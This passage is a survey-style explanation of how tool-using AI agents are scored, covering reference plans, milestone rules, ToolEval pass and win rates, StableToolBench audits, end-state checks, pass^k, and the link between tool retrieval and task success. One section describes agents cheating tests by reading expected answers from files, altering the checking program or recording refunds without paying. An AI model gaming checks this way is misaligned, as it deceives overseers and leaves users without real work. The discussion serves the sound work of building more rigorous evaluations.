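A developer can turn the useful parts of a reference plan into rules and leave the rest open. For the refund task, the rules might require the agent to find the order, verify the customer and issue one refund, with verification before the refund. They might also forbid it to refund more than the customer paid. The agent could do anything else, including looking up the order again or reading the returns policy first.

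The rules for the gold-and-shares request are even shorter. The agent must obtain a gold price, a share price and an exchange rate, in any order. Because these rules specify results instead of tools, a plan can still pass if it uses X2 or makes an extra check of the rate. A plan that stops after M and S fails. A plan that uses the portfolio tool would also fail, because that tool returns the total in yuan without any of the three figures. A better rule for that case would accept the total directly from a reliable tool.

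The ToolSandbox benchmark scores complete runs using milestones that an agent should reach and "minefields" that it should avoid. People have to write these rules for every task, which takes time, so *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draft them from the request and the list of tools, without access to a reference plan.

The model drafts several plans with different strategies. Code discards any draft that uses nonexistent tools or has circular requirements, such as two steps that must each come before the other. A step becomes a milestone if more than half of the remaining drafts include it, and the same vote decides which steps must come before others. As the agent works, a tool call counts towards a milestone only if the agent has already reached the milestones that must come first. An agent that refunded a customer before verifying them would get no credit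 for the refund.

Voting can go wrong when tools are interchangeable, because each milestone names a particular tool. Suppose two of the three drafts for the gold-and-shares request use X and the other uses X2. X wins the vote and becomes a requirement, so an agent that uses X2 may lose marks. If the pool has a third exchange-rate tool and each draft uses a different one, none wins a majority. The rules then don't require an exchange rate, and the plan that stops after M and S could pass. Grouping equivalent tools before the vote would prevent both mistakes.

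When Shi and colleagues tried the method on ToolSandbox with four models, it separated the models' scores more clearly than a judge that assessed each complete run. A wider spread doesn't prove that the method judges better, though, because a method can also widen the gaps by marking some models down for harmless behaviour.

DynSTEER can also end a run early, which cut the agents' steps on ToolSandbox by an average of 18%. It rightly stops a run as soon as the agent takes a forbidden action, but it also stops one after a set number of calls in a row without a new milestone. If that number is too low, the evaluator may cut off an agent that is double-checking its figures or trying a second tool after the first has failed, which would again penalize extra checks and recovery.

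## Pass rate and win rate: judging the result instead of the plan

An evaluator can check only whether the agent completed the task, instead of comparing plans. In the gold-and-shares example, the agent passes if it gives the user the right total in yuan, regardless of which exchange-rate tool it called or the order of its calls. The usual score is the pass rate, but papers use that name for quite different measures.

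### Three meanings of "pass"

In ToolBench, a task passes if a language model judges that the agent completed it. Qin and colleagues call this judging system ToolEval.

In *m&m's*, a plan passes if it runs without an error. Ma and colleagues warn that this measures whether a plan can run, not whether it is correct. They gave Llama-2-13B feedback from a program that checked its plans for nonexistent tools, invalid connections and wrong parameter names. Its pass rate rose from 38% to 68%, but its F1 score for choosing the right tools fell from 42 to 39.

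*Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (Luo, Gema and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "pass rate" to single calls. A call passes if the tool returns anything other than an error, even if the result is irrelevant. In one of the paper's tests on trivia questions, 99.7% of Llama-3-8B's calls passed, but only 55.5% of the tools' responses contained the correct answer. One question asked in which US state Nicole Kidman was born. The model searched Wikipedia for her name, received an article about one of her films, and gave no answer. The search still counts as a pass because it returned an article. Without tools, the same model correctly answered "Hawaii".

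A run of the gold-and-shares example could pass under two of these definitions and fail under the third. If the agent calls X for the exchange rate to euros instead of yuan, all three calls return data and the plan runs to the end, but the user gets the wrong total.

### How ToolEval decides

ToolEval uses ChatGPT as its judge. ChatGPT first classifies the request as solvable or unsolvable. A request is solvable if at least one of the available tools might help, and unsolvable if every tool is irrelevant or the user gave invalid information, such as a bad email address. The verdict then depends on what the agent did.

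| Request | What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Fully resolved the request | Pass |
| Solvable | Tried all the tools, got nothing useful and gave up | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave up after a few calls, or despite getting useful data | Fail |
| Solvable | Gave an incomplete answer despite getting useful data | Fail |
| Solvable | Gave an answer that the judge can't assess | Unsure |
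| Unsolvable | Gave up or refused | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Resolved the request anyway | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Claimed a success that it had made up | Fail |

ChatGPT judges each run at least four times, and the majority verdict counts.

Counting giving up as a pass makes sense when judging the agent. If every exchange-rate tool is down, the best it can do is try them all and tell the user. But the pass rate then includes tasks where users didn't get what they asked for, and an agent can pass because the tools are broken.

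ToolEval's second score, the win rate, comes from comparing two runs on the same request. A run that passed beats one that failed. If both passed or both failed, ChatGPT compares them on six criteria: how much of the needed information the answer contains, how accurately it describes what the agent did, how well it explains any failure, how many milestones the agent reached, how many potentially useful tools it tried, and how few calls it repeated. A tie counts as half a win for each run.

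The criterion about trying more tools favours thoroughness over efficiency. An agent that checks the rate with both X and X2 can beat one that stops at X, even if their totals are identical. TRACE, the efficiency measure from Kim, Park and colleagues, would penalise the extra call.

A higher pass rate doesn't always mean a higher win rate. ChatGPT had a pass rate of 64.8% when it could abandon a failing series of calls and go back to an earlier step. GPT-4 without this search method had a pass rate of 57.2%, yet their win rates were almost equal, at 64.3% for ChatGPT and 64.4% for GPT-4.

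A win rate also depends on the opponent. Three papers used different opponents, so a win rate of 65% means something different in each. Qin and colleagues compared every system with ChatGPT using ReAct, the method that alternates reasoning and tool calls. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT with the search method, and *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-235B with ReAct.

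Qin and colleagues tested the judge on runs from 300 requests for each method. It agreed with people on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of comparisons. The agreement on comparisons may be close to the best possible, because the human experts often disagreed with one another. Some preferred a run that reached the answer in a few calls, while others preferred one that cross-checked its information.

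The judge agrees with people on about 87% of pass-rate verdicts, which is enough to separate strong systems from very weak ones but not to rank systems with similar scores. For example, ToolLLaMA's pass rate was 66.7% and ChatGPT's was 64.8%, a gap of about two points. The judge's errors would mostly cancel out if it made them equally often, and in the same direction, for both models, but we can't tell from the overall agreement rate whether it does.

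### What an audit of ToolBench found

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) re-ran part of ToolBench to check whether its scores could be reproduced. ChatGPT attempted the same 200 tasks six times, three with a single chain of calls and three with the search method. The table shows the averages.

| | Single chain | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged unsolvable | 31 | 60 |
| Answers judged to solve the task | 18 | 20 |
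| Pass rate | 34.0% | 50.7% |

The judge labeled about twice as many tasks unsolvable when the agent used search, though the number should have been the same in both columns because the tasks were the same. This difference accounts for most of search's nearly 17-point lead, since the number of solved tasks barely changed.

In one of the search runs, the judge found that only 17 answers solved the task, but 101 tasks were counted as passes, a pass rate of 50.5%. Of these passes, 68 were tasks judged unsolvable, which the evaluation counted as passes whatever the agent answered. At most 17 came from solved tasks, so at least 16 must have come from the random choices the evaluation made when the judge was unsure. With the same verdicts on solvability, an agent that never answered would have scored at least 34%.

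The evaluation Guo and colleagues describe is more lenient than the rules Qin and colleagues published, under which an agent fails if it falsely claims to have completed an unsolvable request.

The tools had also changed. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to all of ToolBench's APIs, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. The failure rate overstates how many services had disappeared, because parsing errors in the benchmark's copies of the documentation, which the researchers later fixed, caused 26% of all the calls to fail. Most of the remaining failures, about 30% of the calls, came from services that the researchers couldn't reach or weren't authorised to use. Some may have come from bad inputs written by GPT-4 Turbo.

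Scores fell as tools stopped working. On the same 200 tasks, ToolLLaMA with search scored 57% originally and 34% in the re-run.

### Fixing the tools and the tasks

StableToolBench deals with these faults by keeping the tools' behaviour constant, dropping tasks that may be unsolvable, and using a stronger judge.

To keep the tools constant, the researchers stored the responses to about 165,000 past calls. When an agent makes a call, the system first looks for a stored response to the same call. If there is none, it tries the real API. If that fails too, GPT-4 Turbo simulates a response from the API's documentation and up to five real examples. The system stores the new response, so the next agent to make that call gets the same one.

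This made the scores much steadier. GPT-4 with search scored 69.7% with all the working tools available and 69.9% with half of them disabled and replaced by the simulator.

Simulated tool responses are plausible but may be false. For example, a simulated exchange-rate tool returns a believable rate instead of today's, so an agent could calculate a total correctly from that rate and still give the wrong real-world amount. This is acceptable when the test measures whether the agent used its data properly, but the judge can't check the answer against the real world.

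The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 whether each task was solvable, and kept those that "more than two" of the models judged solvable, which literally means all three. This left 765 of the original 1,100 tasks. The filtering removes the free passes for unsolvable tasks, but the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent recognises that it can't do a task.

The resulting score, the solvable pass rate, depends on whether the judge calls each answer solved, unsolved or unsure. The paper lists these verdicts as worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points respectively, but the last two values are almost certainly swapped, and "unsure" should be worth 0.5 and "unsolved" 0. With the printed values, an agent that failed every task would score 50%, and an agent could score 0% only if the judge was unsure about every answer. In the follow-up paper on MirrorAPI, ToolLLaMA scored exactly 0% on one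 group of tasks, which makes more sense if unsolved answers get no points.

The new judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was only slightly better than the old one, GPT-3.5, on the central question of whether an answer solved the task. Measured against labels from three people, GPT-4 Turbo was right 74% of the time and GPT-3.5 68%, a difference of three answers out of 50. The improvement was much clearer when comparing two runs, where accuracy rose from 56% to 78%.

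### How the judge changes the score

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the general-purpose simulator with MirrorAPI, a small model trained to reproduce the responses of more than 7,000 real APIs. On 158 new requests, agents scored about the same with MirrorAPI as with the real tools, but much lower when GPT-4o simulated them. The choice of simulator can therefore affect a pass rate even if the agent and the judge stay the same.

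They also introduced a score called final answer completeness. They reasoned that users care about the answer and not how the agent found it, so the judge receives only the request and the agent's final answer. A small model trained as the judge agreed with each of two human annotators 88.3% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.2% of the time.

The models that labelled the judge's training data had instructions to check whether the answer addresses every part of the request, and to assume that the facts are right unless there is a severe error. An agent that made up the gold price, the share price and the exchange rate could therefore pass. GPT-4o with search scored 45.3% on completeness and 30.9% on the solvable pass rate, whose judge uses ToolEval's original instructions.

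ToolLLaMA's published scores show how much such choices matter. Chen and colleagues counted a run as a pass if it reached a final answer within 200 actions and the answer contained no word such as "sorry". The table compares the score under this rule with four others, all for ToolLLaMA with search.

| Runs | What counts as a pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original runs, 2023 | ChatGPT's verdict, with passes for giving up | 66.7% |
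| Runs released by ToolBench | A final answer without an apology | 49% |
| New runs in StableToolBench, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo's verdict on solvable tasks | 46.6% |
| New runs with MirrorAPI, 2025 | GPT-4o's verdict on solvable tasks | 22.9% |
| Runs released by ToolBench | GPT-4o's verdict on solvable tasks | 8.2% |

The tasks and runs differ between rows, so the choice of judge doesn't explain every gap. For example, GPT-4o accepted fewer of the released runs than of the newer ones partly because the released runs include many calls to broken tools. But both teams that used released runs took them from ToolBench's own repository. About half of those runs ended in something that looked like an answer, though GPT-4o judged that few of them solved a solvable task.

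A new version of the same judge may change the ranking. In February 2024, GPT-4 Turbo with search led GPT-3.5 with search by 73.2% to 68.1% on StableToolBench. In May, when a later version of GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, GPT-4 Turbo with search trailed by 60.6% to 63.0%. Guo and colleagues don't say whether the two judges marked the same answers, so new runs may account for some of the change. A pass rate should come with the name and version of its judge, and it is only safe to compare systems judged by the same version.

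### Checking what the agent changed

When a task requires the agent to change something, a program can often replace the judge. An end-state check tests whether the environment, such as a database, is in the state the task required. The agent can reach that state by any route, and the check always gives the same result for the same final state.

Trivedi, Khot and colleagues (2024) wrote tests for each task in *AppWorld*, the simulation of everyday apps. The tests compare the apps' databases before and after the run to check that the agent made the required changes and no others. If the task is to pay a friend back, an agent that sends the money but also deletes an unrelated message fails.

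*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy on matters such as refunds. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages contained any facts the customer needed.

An end-state check still relies on a reference, but the reference is a result instead of a plan. Like a reference plan, it can fail a good answer when a task has more than one. Suppose a customer asks for a cheaper flight on Friday and two flights qualify. If the reference has only one of them, an agent that books the other fails. Yao and colleagues avoided this by writing tasks with only one correct final state. This makes the scores fairer, but it also makes the requests less like those of real customers, who are often flexible.

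The approach also takes a lot of preparation. Developers have to build a resettable copy of every service the agent can change, and write tests or specify the expected final state for each task. ToolBench could not have done this for its thousands of live web services.

### Passing once and passing every time

An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") to measure this. It is the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

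pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, for instance, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose Agent A always completes 80 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 20, while Agent B has an 80% chance of completing each task.

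| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@4 (at least one success in four) | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pass^4 (four successes in four) | 80% | 41% |

Pass@k is the right measure if someone can check the attempts and keep the best one, such as when a programmer tests several versions of some code. Pass^k suits customer service better, because the model gets only one attempt at each customer's request and a wrong refund may be hard to undo.

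GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so its reliability must have varied from task to task. Some of the variation between attempts comes from the simulated customer, whose wording changes each time.

Scores on such tests have risen greatly. In *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Even at that level, if every attempt at every task had the same 1.3% chance of failing, the model would complete only about 90% of the tasks eight times in a row.

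Smaller models are far behind. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on simulated tools. Its score on τ²-bench's airline tasks rose from 32% to 44%, but its score on telecom tasks fell from 22% to 13%. The average over the three domains rose by only about one point, so it doesn't show either change.

A system that does well on one benchmark can't be assumed to do well on another. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with ToolGate, their method of checking conditions before and after every tool call. On ToolBench, its pass rates were 86% to 93% across the three kinds of task, by ToolEval's measure. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks on real MCP servers, it completed 90% of the financial tasks, but only 45% of the code repository tasks and 36% of the map and navigation tasks. Newer models would presumably do better.

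### Right results for the wrong reasons

Judging only the result works best when the agent can't reach it without doing the task properly. Some tasks don't meet this condition.

An agent may get the right answer by luck. When the exchange-rate tool fails and the agent quotes an old rate from its training data, the total will still be right if the current rate happens to match. A random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Repeated attempts expose random guessing, since eight such guesses in a row are all right only 0.4% of the time. But an agent that always quotes the same remembered rate can pass every attempt, so the evaluator has to change the rate between attempts or check that the figure came from a tool, as PlanBench-XL (Liu, Lin and colleagues) does.

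A read-only task, such as the gold-and-shares request, doesn't change the database, so a check of the end state alone would pass both a perfect run and a run in which the agent did nothing. The evaluator therefore also has to check the answer, which is why τ-bench looks for certain facts in the agent's messages. If the answer changes over time, the evaluator can look up the current value when it scores the run.

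τ-bench checks results with a program instead of a judge, but it has a problem much like ToolBench's free passes when the right action is to refuse. Some of its airline customers ask for changes that the policy forbids, so the database should end up unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Evaluators can detect this problem by including a do-nothing agent in every comparison.

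Harmful side effects are easier to catch, but only where the evaluator looks for them. AppWorld's tests detect unwanted changes in its simulated apps, but they would miss an agent reading a private message it didn't need, because reading changes nothing. An end-state check also misses harm that depends on the order of actions, such as issuing a refund before verifying the customer's identity.

The most serious case is when an agent deliberately exploits the test. It might find the expected answer in a file, alter the program that checks its work, or mark an order as refunded without sending any money. Each counts as a pass if the test checks only the recorded result.

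If some models cheat more than others, cheating can also change their ranking. Suppose one model honestly completes 60 of 100 tasks, while another honestly completes 50 and passes 20 more by cheating. The second model has the higher pass rate, at 70%, but is less useful. Running more attempts per task doesn't fix this, because a model that has found a reliable way to cheat will also have a high pass^k.

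The evidence of cheating is usually in the trajectory, which outcome scores don't measure. Evaluators therefore need to examine how an agent reached its result, at least for a sample of the runs that passed. They can also prevent the agent from accessing the answers and the checking program.

### Combining the result with the route

Some researchers score the result and the route together. Xu and colleagues do this when they train agents, because they consider neither the reference calls nor the final database enough to identify a correct run. Their reward is

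R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

R_traj measures how well the agent's calls match a reference sequence, R_state measures whether the final database is right, and P_length measures how much longer the run is than it should be. The weight α sets the balance between R_traj and R_state, and γ sets the penalty for length.

They trained models with five values of α and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The best accuracy, 41.4%, came from weighting the calls and the database equally. Using only one of them gave worse results. This is good evidence that each part supplies information the other lacks, but it comes from training and doesn't test whether the combined score agrees with people's verdicts on finished runs.

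A weighted sum reduces the faults of its parts but doesn't remove them. With α at 0.5, an agent that does nothing on the gold-and-shares request still gets half the marks, because the database is in the correct state. An agent that uses X2 instead of X gets full marks for the database but may lose some for its calls. In training, this may do little harm as long as better runs usually get higher rewards than worse ones. In a benchmark, a score of 0.5 could mean that the agent did nothing, or that it reached the right result through calls that don't match the reference. Reporting the two scores separately would distinguish these cases more often, and an evaluator could then read the runs in which the scores differ.

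## Do better selection scores mean more completed tasks?

Developers improve retrievers in the hope that agents will complete more tasks. Few experiments test this directly. In those that do, retrieval scores are very strongly linked to task completion when an agent has a fixed list of tools and needs all of them. The link is much weaker when the agent can search again or work around a missing tool.

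### When a needed tool is missing

In October 2026, Zhang had an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt 60 AppWorld tasks twice. In one run, the agent had exactly the APIs labelled as necessary for the task. In the other, it had the 16 APIs ranked highest by COLT, the retriever that learns which tools go together. It could not call any others, apart from a few that provide the user's login details.

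| COLT's list | Tasks | Completed with COLT's list | Completed with the labelled APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained every needed API | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Missed at least one | 39 | 2 | 26 |
| All tasks | 60 | 23 | 46 |

The tasks for which COLT finds every API were also easier in other ways. When given the labelled APIs (last column), the agent completed 95% of them, compared with 67% of the 39 tasks for which COLT misses at least one. But difficulty explains only a small part of the gap in the third column, because supplying the right APIs raised the number of those 39 tasks completed from 2 to 26. The other 13 failed even with the labelled APIs, so having the right tools is not always enough.

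Incomplete lists also made the agent less efficient. With COLT's lists, it took a median of 32 steps, compared with 19 when it had the labelled APIs, and used about twice as many prompt tokens. It tried to call an API it didn't have in 30 of the 60 runs with COLT's lists, compared with 8 with the labelled APIs.

This is a harsh test because the list was fixed and the agent had no way to look for missing tools. AppWorld makes it harsher, since few of its APIs have substitutes and the agent can't reach the apps' data any other way. Zhang used one model and one environment, and the groups are small. Even a true success rate of 87% would produce 21 successes in a row about one time in twenty. The experiment shows that completeness (having every needed tool on the list) predicts which tasks will succeed. It doesn't show how many more tasks the agent would complete with a better retriever, because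 all the lists came from the same one.

### Replacing labelled tools with retrieved ones

Shi and colleagues tested several retrievers on ToolBench by replacing the labelled APIs with retrieved ones. On one group of requests, GPT-3.5's pass rate fell from 62.0% to 50.6% when its tools came from bge-large, a general-purpose semantic retriever.

They then trained retrievers on more than 200,000 examples from three tool-use datasets, and report that this raised pass rates by 10% to 20%. One of the datasets was ToolBench, so the training examples included requests like those in the test. ToolBench's developers had also trained their retriever on its requests, which may be why they saw no overall loss when they made the same replacement in 2023.

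These pass rates may understate the harm from bad retrieval. ToolBench's judge passes an agent that gives up when every available tool is irrelevant, so an agent with a bad enough shortlist can pass without completing the task.

In a more demanding comparison, Fang and Glass gave the same model, Qwen3-30B, tools found by different search methods and measured its pass rate on two groups of StableToolBench tasks. The completeness scores in the table come from retrieval tests on datasets from the same sources as their training data, including ToolBench.

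| Search method | Completeness@10 | Pass rate, pool of 13,000 tools | Pass rate, pool of 1,600 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | 47.8% | 51.9% | 40.3% |
| Rough plan added to the request | 51.2% | 51.9% | 41.0% |
| Re-Invoke | 56.8% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| ToolQP | 59.9% | 60.2% | 48.3% |

ToolQP, the paper's own method, had the best retrieval score and the best pass rates. Re-Invoke, which extracts the user's aims from the request and adds invented example requests to the tool documentation, scored nearly as well on completeness. It raised the pass rate by 6 points on one group but lowered it by almost 12 on the other. Two other methods, which expand the request with related terms or an imaginary tool definition, also improved completeness but raised neither pass rate by more than a tenth of a point.

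The completeness scores are averages over several datasets, so Re-Invoke may have retrieved badly for the second group of tasks without its average showing it. A developer who relied on that average would still have chosen a method that made the agent worse on those tasks.

*FitText* (2026) compares the effects of better retrieval and a better planning model. Changing the retrieval strategy raised the pass rate substantially and consistently, while stronger planning models made little difference. Retrieval was therefore the main bottleneck in that system, which used OpenAI's older o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

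### What irrelevant tools cost

Irrelevant tools don't lower recall, but they give the model more chances to choose wrongly. *HumanMCP* measured this with 500 requests, for each of which the model had to pick the one correct tool from a list padded with others. When the list grew from 10 tools to 100, accuracy fell from about 98% to 88% for all three models tested (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash). All three are small and now old.

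Newer models still make some of these mistakes. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and forced it to choose exactly one tool. When the list had five tools and the right one was among them, Claude picked it 87.1% of the time. The figure was 93.1% with a method that varied the list's length and showed 2.2 tools on average.

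But these two percentages cover different requests, because the shorter lists left out the right tool more often, presumably on the harder requests. The five-tool list did best over all requests, with 73.3% correct. The one-tool list got 65.0%, because the retriever's first choice was wrong for the other 35.0%.

The trade-off was clearest on 23 requests for which the retriever had ranked the right tool second to fifth. With five tools, Claude chose correctly on 60.9% of them. The shorter lists had fewer irrelevant tools, and Claude chose correctly 76.8% of the time when they included the right one. But they included it only 62.3% of the time, which lowered Claude's overall accuracy to 48%.

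In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the steps of worked mathematics solutions into tools and varied which ones a model received. The table shows the share of problems solved with only the labelled tools, with the labelled tools plus five other mathematical tools, and with only the other five.

| Model | Labelled tools | Five others added | Only the five others | Problems on which it used a labelled tool set |
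|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 89.1% |

The three strongest models did almost as well with the extra tools, but this is weak evidence that irrelevant tools are harmless, because these models could do most of the mathematics without tools. In the fourth column, recall is zero by construction, yet the strongest models solved about 98% to 99% of the problems. A retrieval score can predict success only on tasks where the model needs the tools.

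Other 2026 results come from tasks that do require tools. Every AppWorld task in Zhang's test needed at most 12 APIs, so COLT's lists of 16 always included at least four unnecessary ones. The agent still completed all 21 tasks for which the list included every API needed. Partee and colleagues compared their tool search with a fixed list of 100 tools in the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Search cut input tokens by 17% with Codex and 40% with Claude Code, and lowered the bill in all 14 runs, but the agents completed no more tasks. Their employer, Arcade, sells the search system, so they had a commercial reason to report any gain in completed tasks. For agents like these, the main drawback of listing 100 tools seems to be the added expense.

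### Showing the model everything

A system can skip retrieval and put the whole pool in the prompt. Zhang calculated that this would take 64,874 tokens for AppWorld and 59,278 for MCP-Bench, both of which fit easily in a current model's context window. Zhang did not run the agent this way, so its success rate with the full pool is unknown.

With the full pool, an agent would process every tool definition again at each step. Over 19 steps, the median with the labelled APIs, that would come to about 1.2 million tokens of tool definitions per task. Zhang's runs with the labelled APIs used about 120,000 prompt tokens per task in total. Even AnyTool's search, at about 100,000 tokens per AppWorld request, uses fewer tokens than two steps with the full pool would.

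Retrieval has also produced more correct choices in larger tool pools, provided the retriever is good enough. *HumanMCP* gave Gemini 2.0 Flash either all 2,000 tools or a retriever's top ten.

| What the model received | Right tool in the top ten | Model chose the right tool |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 tools | Not applicable | 65% |
| Top ten by BM25 (word matching) | 61% | 59% |
| Top ten by TF-IDF (also word matching) | 75% | 68% |
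| Top ten by a semantic retriever | 88% | 76% |

In this test, a better retrieval score meant a better final choice. The model can't choose a tool it doesn't receive, so BM25 could not have matched the full pool, however well the model chose from its shortlist. But the test ends when the model names a tool, so it doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task.

*Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports Anthropic's internal tests of stronger models with large tool libraries. Letting the models search for tools raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Search removed 49% of Opus 4's failures and 42% of Opus 4.5's, so the proportional benefit was almost as large for Opus 4.5, which had fewer failures to begin with.

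Searching also demands more of the model. Zhang cites results from GatewayBench, a comparison of systems that connect agents to MCP servers. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-5.1 lowered task success by an average of 37.6 points in systems where the agent had to find its tools, but by only 11.9 points in systems that showed it every tool. An agent can therefore become much worse at using a retriever even if the retriever's scores stay the same.

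### When the agent can search again

Recall@K usually scores one search made before the agent starts work, a limitation that Shi and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiments.

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result of a single search can be misleading. It tested agents on 175 office and programming tasks in a simulated software company with 18,505 tools. A search using the task description returned only 16.2% of the labelled tools in its top 20 results. GPT-4.1 found 44.9% by writing its own searches during the task, even though it retrieved fewer tools (13.5 on average).

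Agents often learn what to look for from the tools they have already found. In one run, an agent found a tool for sending a message, noticed that it required a username, and searched for a way to look one up. The stronger models often worked out what else they needed from a tool's parameters, while weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 tended to search again only after a call had failed.

Repeating failed searches can greatly improve an agent's chance of finding every tool it needs. Suppose a task needs six tools and each search has a 60% chance of finding the one it is looking for. With one search per tool, the agent finds all six only 5% of the time. If it notices every missing tool and searches for it again, the figure rises to 35%, and with a third attempt to 67%. Repeated searches help less in practice, because they may miss a poorly described tool every time, and the agent may not notice that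 a tool is missing.

Developers can also tell an agent when to search. The instructions in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) tell it to check the tools it already has and, if none can advance the task, to search for one operation that turns something it has into something it needs. For the gold-and-shares request, an agent with dollar prices but no exchange-rate tool would search for a way to convert dollars to yuan. The agent can then complete the task with an extra search instead of failing because a tool was missing.

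*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests whether agents can work out what unfamiliar tools do by trying them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 completed every series of five linked tasks, even when calls failed at random. A weaker Qwen model's completion rate fell to 35% when calls could fail at random. The best current models therefore recover well from failed calls in simple environments, but not every model does.

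Code can sometimes take the place of a tool. The file-storage service in *TheMCPCompany* has just 11 tools for basic operations such as uploading and downloading, so agents often edited spreadsheets with Python libraries instead. A benchmark that listed a spreadsheet tool as required would have marked that tool as missing. But code can't replace a tool that controls access to a service. On tasks in Microsoft's Azure cloud, GPT-4.1 and o3 often tried command-line programs instead of the tools provided, failed, and gave up.

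### Comparing scores across models

Few studies report both retrieval scores and task success for the same models, and each of these studies covers only a handful. The table shows the results from *TheMCPCompany*, where recall is the share of labelled tools that the model found over all its searches.

| Model | Recall | Success with search | Success with labelled tools | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
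| Opus 4.1 | 69.7% | 39.4% | 48.0% | 8.6 |
| Sonnet 4 | 60.0% | 39.4% | 47.4% | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 58.7% | 42.3% | 44.6% | 2.3 |
| o3 | 53.1% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.9% | 27.4% | 36.0% | 8.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.8% | 22.9% | 38.9% | 16.0 |

Recall and success with search have a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But models that search well are usually better at other parts of the task too. The last column removes some of this effect by showing how many points each model lost when it had to search. If recall were decisive, models with higher recall would lose less. The correlation of −0.60 between recall and loss fits this, but it disappears without GPT-5-mini. Opus 4.1 had the highest recall and still lost 8.6 points. GPT-5 missed about two-fifths of the labelled tools but lost only 2.3 points, probably in part because the company's services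 often have several tools for the same action.

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also examined the tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with the labelled tools but failed with search. Search errors caused fewer of these failures than they expected. In half of these tasks, the agent found the right tools but didn't follow the instructions, for example by deleting only some of the repositories it was supposed to. The researchers suspect that searching makes the model worse at following instructions by adding to the context and the work. If so, searching can hurt performance in a way that recall doesn't measure.

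*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *m&m's*, also reports both recall and task success. It tests agents that work with images and search a pool of 511 tools, typically six or seven times per task. Across six models, recall and task success correlate at 0.80, but only at about 0.4 without the weakest model, GLM 4.6V. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus found almost the same share of the expected tools, 86.9% and 87.9%, but completed 33.7% and 48.8% of the tasks. The stronger models' failures came more from misreading images, which better retrieval wouldn't fix, than from poor planning.

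Plan scores have a similar weakness. For the five models in the earlier TRAJECT-Bench table, exact match with the reference plan and correct answers on the hard requests have a correlation of 0.90. But GPT-5 mini was only two points ahead of Claude 3.7 on exact match and more than 13 points ahead on correct answers. The plan scores separate the strong group from the weak one, but a developer could not have relied on them to choose between these two models.
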